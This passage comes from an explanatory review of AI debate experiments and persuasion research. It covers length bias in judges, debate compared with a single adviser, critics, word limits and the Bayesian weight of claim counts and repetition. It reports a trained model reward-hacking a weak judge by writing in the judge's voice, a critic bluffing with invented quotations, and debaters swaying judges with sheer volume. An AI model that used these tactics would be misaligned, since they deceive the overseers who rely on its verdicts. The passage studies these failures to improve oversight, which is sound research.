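The opponent also couldn't reply to the extra reason, because the researchers kept the other side's speeches the same as in the plain debate to make the two versions comparable. Nobody pointed out that pockets are common or that the colonel was too clumsy and noisy to be a thief. The experiment therefore shows the possible effect of a claim that goes unanswered, as some would in a real debate where one side makes too many to deal with, but not what happens when the opponent can choose which claims to attack.

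#### The debates that the researchers kept

Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on six models before showing it to people. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated and tested a new version. This is a reasonable way to find out whether manipulation can work, but it means the 8.6 points come from manipulations selected for their success on models, not from typical ones. If people and models respond to some of the same things, a random sample of longer cases would have moved people less.

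The filter may also make the models' own verdicts look more biased than they are. In the sixteen debates with a longer side, 25 of the 96 model verdicts moved towards that side and none moved away. But the filter guaranteed at least sixteen of those 25 changes and ruled out any in the other direction.

The results are also limited because all sixteen debates came from only four puzzles. The statistical model treats the judges as independent, even though those who read about the same puzzle saw much of the same text. A single unusually good reason, like the one about the colonel's pockets, could account for much of the effect in its puzzle.

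#### Judges who were right about half the time

The judges named the culprit about 52 percent of the time across all the debates and about 51 percent of the time in the plain debates, which is hardly better than guessing. Readers of the website that the puzzles came from had the whole story, and in all four cases they cast more guilty votes for the culprit than for any other suspect. The comparison is rough, because those readers could vote on several suspects, but it suggests that judges lost useful information when they heard the story only from two advocates.

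Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, in every version of the debate, the truthful side spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two, so a difference in difficulty between the two pairs could also explain the gap. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that the second speaker had the advantage when models took turns arguing about moral and other subjective questions. Speaking order probably matters, but these four stories aren't enough to establish which position is better.

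People were also poor at spotting the manipulation. Of those who judged a debate with a longer side, 35 percent correctly said which side had argued in a biased way, and 21 percent also recognised length as the problem. Of those who judged a plain debate, 49 percent reported biased arguing too. Judges who identified the altered side were less likely to have chosen it (48 percent against 63 percent). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them from it, but they answered the question after giving their verdict, and people may be reluctant to call the side they have just chosen biased.

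### Debate compared with a single adviser

People did better in two experiments that measured their beliefs both before and after the debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Both teams recruited some people whose general beliefs about the topic were mistaken.

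| Human judges | Right before → after a debate | Right before → after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, 68 people served as judges in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. The debaters and the adviser were all GPT-4o. The adviser did the most harm when it argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the true one, and only 49 percent of them kept the true answer. Judges who held mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a true answer to a false one in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with the adviser. Judges with sceptical views also became more accurate, by 7 points after debates and 5 points after sessions with the adviser, but the difference was not significant.

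The results on science and technology are weaker than they look. The 16-point gain after a debate was significant (p = .028), but the percentages imply that the group had only about 92 people. That group also began well below 50 percent, while the group with a single adviser began at 51, so part of the gain may be due to a starting score that was low by chance. The final 57.6 percent is not reliably better than guessing, and the 9-point lead over the adviser's group could also be due to chance.

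The researchers also combined the verdicts of several people by vote, without letting them discuss the case, and the groups were right 62.5 percent of the time after a debate, up from 43.1 percent. Discussion did not improve the result. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 also did better, and were right 74 percent of the time. Confidence would be a useful sign of accuracy if this held generally, but in the detective experiment even the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

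#### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of every debate, and weaker models acted as judges, answering once before reading the debate and again afterward.

| Model judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
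| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The contrast with people is partly due to different starting accuracies. A judge who is right 85 percent of the time can gain at most 15 points from a debate but can lose up to 85, while people who are right 41 percent of the time have more room to improve. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50 percent, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve significantly.

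Gemma's loss of accuracy is harder to explain away. This small model knew most of the answers, but after reading two equally long cases it did no better than guessing. Kim and Khashabi saw something similar when they gave models a rival answer with full reasoning. For a judge like Gemma, a case for the right answer does not fully undo the harm done by a fluent case for the false one, even when the two are equally long.

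### When a weak judge checks the critic's claims

The debaters in these experiments had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Elasky and colleagues dropped that requirement. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic.

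The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Macro-F1 is better than plain accuracy here because a judge that approved every solution would have high accuracy if most solutions were right. The table shows how many points the critic added.

| Debaters and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
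| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

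Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken, summarising the criticism instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and neither condition was met in the failed pairings, so it is not clear which matters more. But the judges' failure to check is familiar in persuasion research. They could have examined the argument but relied on the fact that somebody had objected.

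When the researchers removed the rebuttals and showed the judge only the solution and the critic's first statement, the judge did as well as with the full debate. A single objection therefore brought nearly all the benefit. These problems suit short objections, though, because one input on which a program fails is enough to refute it, whereas a claim about housing policy rarely has a flaw that can be shown in a line.

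### A critic without a word limit

The clearest evidence about volume in debate comes from training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. A model trained this way tends to learn how to please the judge instead of how to solve the problem, which is known as reward hacking. One trick this model learned was to write comments in the judge's voice. To counter this, the researchers had the same model also play a critic, which was rewarded more the more often the judge rejected the solution.

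In early runs the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer during training, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues put this down to verbosity bias in the judge. They give no numbers for this result, so we can't tell how long the critiques became or how the judge's accuracy changed. They also did not test whether the critic won because it used more words, raised more objections or raised more skilful ones.

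The critic is unlikely to have won by being right. The solver's answers were correct a little under two-thirds of the time at the start of training. If its accuracy was similar in the early runs, a critic that won almost every time must have beaten many correct solutions.

The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. With these limits, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones throughout training, whereas without a critic it got steadily worse. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points lost by relying on a weak judge, or about 45 percent. Accuracy also held up over further training instead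 of falling, which is more useful because someone without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

A 150-word limit didn't entirely solve the problem. At that length the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate. The researchers concede that a limit can also hurt the truthful side, because it can keep a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

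### Rules that limit how much a debater can say

All of these experiments restricted the debaters in some way, but few tested what the restriction did.

| Experiment | Limits on the debaters | Did the researchers measure the limit's effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Three speeches each, a set plan for every speech, facts from the story only | Partly: one side sometimes got four more sentences, which contained new reasons |
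| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds, with reference sources to cite | No, every debate had the same rounds and sources |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Three turns each, up to 100 words a turn | No, every debate had the same limit |
| Elasky and colleagues | Two rounds of speeches | Yes, for the number of rounds: removing rebuttals made no measurable difference |
| Kenton and colleagues | 50 to 150 words for critiques and rebuttals, with lower rewards for going over | Only by comparison with early runs that had no limit, described without figures |

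Carro and colleagues set their limit to keep human judges' attention. It may also have helped the judges, but nobody can tell from the results, because the experiment did not include longer debates for comparison. The effect of using three rounds in the COVID-19 experiment is unknown for the same reason.

The good results may not carry over to debates without length limits. In the science debates, each side could write about 300 words in total, roughly the length of one message from the unrestricted AI persuaders in the 2026 conversation experiments. Unrestricted debate might still help, since the truthful side could also write more. But in the one experiment that let a debater write freely with a model as judge, the critic won nearly every time.

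#### False quotations and repeated points

A word limit does not stop a debater from making false claims. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic, still under a word limit, then learned to bluff by making up quotations from the solution and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. A program could easily catch the made-up quotations by searching the solution for them, but checking whether the solver misread the problem takes some understanding of it.

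Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, whose verdicts deteriorated less during training. The solver ended up nearly as accurate as it was with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, the reply made no difference, which is consistent with what Elasky and colleagues found when they removed rebuttals. The improvement did not come from a calmer exchange, since the solver used its reply partly to accuse the critic in capital letters.

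Repetition also takes a debater little effort. A word limit discourages it indirectly, because repeating a sentence leaves less room for new ones. Deducting points for repetition would be more direct, but rewording a claim seems to work about as well as repeating it exactly. A judge or program would therefore have to recognise the same claim in different words, which is harder than counting words.

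#### Equal words and unequal claims

Even under a strict word limit, a debater may not be able to answer everything the other side says, because a claim usually takes fewer words to make than to refute. To use invented figures, suppose a claim takes 15 words and a refutation takes 40. If both debaters have the same word limit, and one only makes claims while the other only refutes them, the second can answer three of every eight claims.

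| Words allowed per side | Claims made | Claims refuted | Claims left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 600 | 40 | 15 | 25 |

A tighter limit reduces the number of unanswered claims from 25 to 5, which makes the judge's job easier. The share left unanswered stays at five in eight. If only the debater answering the claims had a limit, that share would rise towards one.

Limiting the number of claims would change the share. If each side were allowed three claims and 120 words, it could answer all of its opponent's claims. But it would be hard to decide what counts as one claim, because a debater could pack several into a sentence. Even the research assistants who counted arguments in the legal submissions rarely agreed.

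## When the number of claims is evidence

A judge who leans towards the side with more claims is not necessarily making a mistake. It depends on how likely each side was to produce that many claims. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × P(this many claims | the side is right) / P(this many claims | the side is wrong)

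The likelihood ratio compares how likely a side is to make a given number of claims if it is right with how likely it is to do so if it is wrong. If a side that is right is three times as likely to make twenty claims as a side that is wrong, hearing twenty claims triples the odds that the side is right, and a judge who started at 50 percent should move to 75 percent. If both are equally likely to make twenty claims, the ratio is 1 and the number of claims should not change her estimate, though their content may.

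### Findings that come more easily to the side that is right

Suppose ten teams independently test a drug. In this invented example, each team has a 60 percent chance of a favourable result if the drug works and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. The table shows how probable a judge should think it is that the drug works, having started at 50 percent.

| Favourable results out of ten | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the drug works |
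|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.95 | 66% |
| 7 | 23.9 | 96% |

The number of findings matters a great deal here because each test gave a useless drug another chance to fail. If the judge knows that three teams got favourable results and seven found nothing, the ten results together count against the drug. If only three teams had run tests and all had succeeded, her confidence that the drug works would have risen to 89 percent. She needs to know how many tests were run, but a persuader rarely mentions the ones that failed.

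The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, use an election with ten voters to illustrate the problem. Someone who knows all the voters' views tells you that three particular voters support candidate A. If he is a friend, this suggests that A will win, because you assume that he picked typical voters. It is a weak argument if he is trying to convince you that A will win, because he may have looked for three supporters.

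Glazer and Rubinstein give no probabilities, but we can calculate them by assuming that each voter is equally likely to support either candidate. A then has a majority 38 percent of the time. If the friend picked three voters at random and all three support A, the chance of a majority rises to 77 percent. If the persuader picked them, it rises only to 40 percent, because he could have found three supporters in almost every possible electorate.

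The persuader could settle the matter by naming six supporters, if you could confirm each one. The number is conclusive here because there are only ten voters and he can't invent any.

### A speaker who can argue for either side

Few disputes have a fixed stock of facts, as the example of the ten voters does. Suppose a debater can find twenty plausible claims 90 percent of the time when he is right and 60 percent of the time when he is wrong. Twenty claims then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise a judge's confidence that he is right from 50 to 60 percent. For a more skilful debater the figures might be 99 and 95 percent, and twenty claims should raise her confidence only to 51 percent. The better a speaker is at producing claims, the less a judge can infer from their number about whether he is right.

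Language models are close to this limit. In the conversation experiments, GPT-4o made fewer than ten claims per conversation without an instruction to use facts and more than 25 with one, so the number mostly reflected the instruction. In the detective debates, the researchers gave the longer case to the truthful side and the lying side equally often, so length had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and was no evidence of which side was truthful. A judge who moved towards a side because its case was longer was mistaken, though she could not have known how the researchers had designed the debates.

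A short list can be more revealing than a long one. If the skilful debater wants to make twenty claims and can't, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 5 against him, and the judge should lower the probability that he is right from 50 to 17 percent. But he will seldom fall short, and he may also stop early because he knows that weak arguments can make strong ones less persuasive.

### Repeats and shared sources

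Suppose three newspapers print the same report from a news agency that is right 80 percent of the time. If the newspapers only copied the report, a reader should be 80 percent confident in it whether she reads it in one or in all three. If she treated them as three independent sources, each right 80 percent of the time, she would multiply even odds by four for each newspaper and end up at 98 percent. If each newspaper did some checking of its own, her confidence should fall somewhere in between.

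Three claims that all come from one survey are together about as strong as the survey, so a judge should count separate sources rather than claims where she can. When one speaker repeats a claim, the repetition normally adds no evidence, because he would have repeated it whether or not it was true.

### When it is rational to believe a repeated statement

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* describes conditions in which repetition is evidence about whether a statement is true. In its model, a source draws statements from a stock of true and false ones, and the source's credibility determines how much more often it draws a true one than a false one. In a simplified version that ignores the limited size of the stock, each hearing of a statement doubles the odds that it is true if the source is twice as likely to pick any given true statement as any given false one.

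| Times heard | Source favours true statements 2 to 1 | No preference | Source favours false statements 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 11% |

The argument requires a source that is more likely to tell the truth than not but sometimes makes errors, since hearing a statement once from a perfect source would settle the matter. The simplified version shows that the argument also assumes each repetition is a fresh draw. If a source picks a statement once and then repeats it for effect, the later repetitions should not change the odds.

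*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports an experiment testing the model's main prediction, that repetition should increase belief less when the source is unreliable. Nearly 5,000 people first saw 16 news headlines three times and rated whether they would like, comment on or share them. Twelve of the headlines were true for half of the participants, and only four were true for the other half. Later, participants rated how much they believed these headlines and new ones on a 100-point scale.

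Repetition raised belief much less when most headlines were false. In that condition, most participants showed no effect and some lowered their ratings of repeated headlines. This is good evidence that people adjust to the quality of their sources, because the researchers controlled the share of true headlines. The effects were small in both conditions (under four points), so the experiment is less informative about cases where repetition changes minds substantially.

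A second experiment, with 2,484 people, used statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Participants' trust in the speaker to tell the truth predicted the effect of repetition better than the other qualities the researchers measured, such as how plausible or surprising a statement was. The researchers did not randomise trust, though, and people who trust a politician may also have heard more of his statements before.

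The researchers acknowledge that repetition in a laboratory may differ from repetition elsewhere. The experimenter chooses which statements to repeat, usually without regard to whether they are true, so repetition is not evidence that a statement is true. People who rate repeated statements as truer may be following a habit that serves them well when they read a mostly accurate newspaper but would mislead them when they listen to a debater, who repeats whatever helps his side.

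### One voice that sounds like several

Treating the number of claims as evidence would do little harm if people discounted repetition from a single speaker. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) tested whether they do in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*. They told 177 students about a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners who had discussed whether the state should preserve open space. Some students read one favourable comment from Jim, some read three from Jim, and others read one each from Jim, Mark and John. All the comments gave the same reason, outdoor recreation, in different words.

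| Comments read | Estimated support in the group (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| One from Jim | 4.66 |
| Three from Jim | 5.43 |
| One each from three people | 6.22 |

The students did distinguish three people from one, but Jim's repetition still raised their estimates. Weaver and colleagues write that one person repeating an opinion three times had, on average, 90 percent of the influence of three people. That figure is easy to misread because it seems to compare the ratings themselves, and by that measure a single comment from Jim already has 75 percent of the influence of three people. Compared with a single comment, two more comments from Jim added 0.77 points and two more people added 1.56, so a repeat added about half as much as a new person.

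Part of Jim's gain may have been reasonable. The students had read that the comments were randomly selected from the discussion, so three favourable comments and no hostile ones were some evidence about the group's opinion, even if one man made all three.

In another experiment, researchers gave 305 students an email from a member of an invented Belgian party who wanted it to take a more moderate position. For some students, two identical copies appeared below the email, as if through a software error. These students estimated that 44 percent of the party agreed with him, while those who saw the email once estimated 38 percent. The result held among the 271 who correctly reported that there was one author and that the copies were identical. Copies made by a program are not evidence of a party's views, so the higher estimate was a mistake, though a small one (d = 0.28).

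Knowing a group's position protected people from the effect of repetition for a while. When the email came from a Republican, whose party's position the students knew, repetition did not change their estimates of what Republicans in general thought. But in a study at Princeton about a proposal that most students there were known to oppose, this protection disappeared after participants spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article.

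These students estimated how popular an opinion was but did not say whether they shared it. In an earlier experiment that Weaver and colleagues describe, one student who gave three arguments for comprehensive exams persuaded his peers no more than when he gave one. Mistaking one person's repetition for wide agreement matters most for people who take popularity as a sign of truth, such as someone who reads that "many experts" hold a view but has come across the same expert three times.

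### Counting one source several times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied shared sources in a setting with a correct answer. Students in Bonn guessed how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for better guesses. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Everyone knew how the numbers were produced and had to pass a test on it.

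| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Messages with A mixed in | 12 | 10.5 | 11 | 6 | 9.88 |

The two rows contain the same information. Someone who sees the second row can double each average and subtract 12 to recover 9, 10 and 0. If she averages the four messages instead, she counts A's estimate several times, a mistake called correlation neglect. In this task, the median answer was 8 among students who saw the separate estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the mixed messages. The container held 10 items, so the mistake happened to help. Over many tasks it helps or hurts by chance, and it pulls beliefs too far towards whatever the common source reports. The students who saw mixed messages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of the average variable earnings.

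Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect on a scale where 0 means a person removed the overlap completely and 1 means they ignored it. Most people were close to one end or the other. The median was 0.68 among students who saw mixed messages and 0.05 among those who saw separate estimates. Tripling the payments made students take longer, but the median was still 0.65, so laziness is not a good explanation for the neglect.

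A simpler version with two computers and one average eliminated the mistake. The researchers then kept two computers but reported their estimates in three overlapping messages. One of the messages was the correct answer, so the task took no more arithmetic than before, yet average neglect rose by 0.34. This result is the most relevant to long lists of claims, because the extra messages added no information and made the overlap harder to notice.

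The size of the mistake varied a good deal, with medians of 0.24 and 0.39 in two other versions of the main task that used slightly different procedures. Students also did better when they alternated between separate and mixed messages, which drew their attention to the difference. An opponent in a debate might have a similar effect by pointing out that four of the other side's claims come from one report. A judge without such an opponent is worse off than these students, who had a diagram showing where every number came from.

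### Checking five claims

A judge who can't learn much from the number of claims can check some of them. Suppose she picks five at random and can tell for certain whether each is true. The calculations that follow are this reference's own arithmetic. If a share q of a long list is false, the chance that she finds at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

Her chance of finding at least one false claim is about 41 percent when 10 percent of the claims are false and 83 percent when 30 percent are. The formula doesn't include the length of the list and is exact for a very long one. On a short list her chance is a little higher, because she never checks the same claim twice.

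| False claims in the list | 10 claims | 40 claims | Very long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50% | 43% | 41% |
| 30 percent | 92% | 85% | 83% |
| Exactly one | 50% | 12.5% | near 0 |

A speaker can't hide errors by talking longer if they are spread evenly through his case. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 conversation experiments, about 30 percent of the claims were wrong, so a judge who checked five would usually find an error. But the newer model in the disclosure experiment got 95.7 percent of its claims right, and a judge who checked five of them would find no errors about four times in five.

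The bottom row is more worrying. If a case depends on one claim and that claim is false, the judge finds it half the time in a list of ten but only one time in eight in a list of forty. Even if the thirty extra claims are all true, they make her less likely to find the false one.

### Which verdict rules volume can beat

Suppose one side makes 40 claims, 30 percent of them false, and the other makes 10, 10 percent of them false. The judge checks five from each side, strikes out any false ones and chooses the side with more claims left. The first side always wins, because it has at least 35 left and its opponent has at most 10. Checking doesn't affect the result here, and under this rule a speaker can win by adding claims of any quality.

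She does better if she ignores the totals and compares how many of the five failed on each side. By the formula for long lists, the more accurate side has fewer failures 66 percent of the time, the sides tie 24 percent of the time, and the less accurate side has fewer failures 10 percent of the time. Adding more claims of the same quality doesn't change these figures.

A speaker could still get round this rule by adding true but irrelevant claims. If 3 of his 10 claims are false and he adds 20 true, irrelevant ones, his error rate falls from 30 to 10 percent, and the chance that five checks find an error falls from 92 to 43 percent. The judge can prevent this by discarding irrelevant claims before she draws five to check, which requires some understanding of the subject but no outside evidence.

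Rejecting any side that makes one false claim is harder to exploit, but it penalizes honest speakers for making more claims. Suppose a careful speaker gets 5 percent of his claims wrong and his opponent can check them all. The chance of at least one error is 40 percent if he makes ten claims and 87 percent if he makes forty. The rule would make sense if his conclusion needed every claim to be true, as in a chain of reasoning where each step depends on the last, but it makes little sense if he offered forty separate reasons and one was wrong.

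None of these rules deals well with a single crucial flaw. A better way is to ask each speaker, before any checking, to name the few claims on which his conclusion depends. If he names five, the judge can check them all, however long his full case was. If he leaves out the false one, she can ask whether the conclusion still follows from the five he named. An opponent who knows where the flaw is can also point to it, so the judge doesn't have to find it by chance, though she then has to check the objection too.

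### A listener who can verify only part of a case

The model in Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, centers on asking a speaker to commit to his claims before a listener checks them. The speaker can say anything, but the listener can verify only one fact. He always wants her to say yes, while she wants to do so only when it is justified. She chooses her decision rule in advance to make as few mistakes as possible.

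In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker only if he did well in both of his last two jobs, but she has time to call only one of his former bosses. A worker who did well in just one job can tell the same story as a worker who did well in both. Whichever boss she calls, a worker who did well only in that boss's job will pass. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the probability of refusing the worker who did well in both jobs, plus the probabilities of hiring each of the two who did well in only one, must be at least 1. They call this the L-principle. If all four combinations of good and bad jobs are equally likely, every rule errs at least 25 percent of the time. Refusing everyone also errs 25 percent of the time, so calling one boss can't lower her error rate below that.

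Checking helps more in another example, where the listener should say yes if at least two of three facts favour the speaker. She asks him to name two favourable facts and verifies one, chosen by a coin toss. A speaker with two or three favourable facts always passes. A speaker with only one must add a false claim, and gets caught half the time. The listener's chance of a mistake is 3 in 16, or about 19 percent, compared with 25 percent for the best rule that leaves nothing to chance. The gain comes from the speaker not knowing which claim she will check. A judge who always checked the opening claims of a speech would lose this advantage, because the speaker could put his false claims later.

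In their 2006 model, the speaker can't lie but can show only some of the facts. There are five facts, each as likely to support him as not, and the listener wants to say yes if at least three do. If he may show three, she should say yes to any three supporting facts, and she will never be wrong. If he may show only two and she says yes to any two supporting facts, she is wrong whenever exactly two facts support him, which happens 31 percent of the time.

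Suppose the facts are the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward. The best rule is for the listener to say yes only if the speaker can cite two supporters of the same sex. A speaker who deserves a yes has at least three supporters, and two of them must be of the same sex, so he can always persuade her. A speaker with exactly two supporters can wrongly persuade her only when both are of the same sex, which is true of four of the ten possible pairs. Her chance of a mistake falls to 12.5 percent.

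Bayes' rule shows why the listener's rule works. A speaker who is right can always produce either kind of pair. A speaker who is wrong can produce some pair in 62.5 percent of cases but a matching pair in only 25 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.6 for any pair and 4 for a matching one, although both consist of two facts. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that the best rules of this kind don't need to be random, and that the listener has no reason to abandon them after hearing the speaker.

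The rule works only if the listener knows that there are exactly five facts and that they matter equally, and if the speaker can't make any up. Few real disputes are like that. But a judge can often apply the same idea by asking for evidence that a speaker would struggle to find if he were wrong, such as a prediction that came true or an admission by someone on the other side. One such item can deserve more weight than twenty that anyone could have found.

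Speakers will also adapt to the rule they expect listeners to use. *Selected Facts* models a speaker who chooses which fact to reveal. He does not always choose the strongest fact in his favour, so the listener has to allow for the possibility that he is understating his case. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a speaker who addresses many people, each of whom can pay to verify what he says. When checking becomes cheaper, his best message becomes less informative, because more people would check a message that changed their beliefs a lot. The model does not cover the number of claims in a message, but a debater who expects a judge to check five claims has a similar reason to make his claims too vague to be false.
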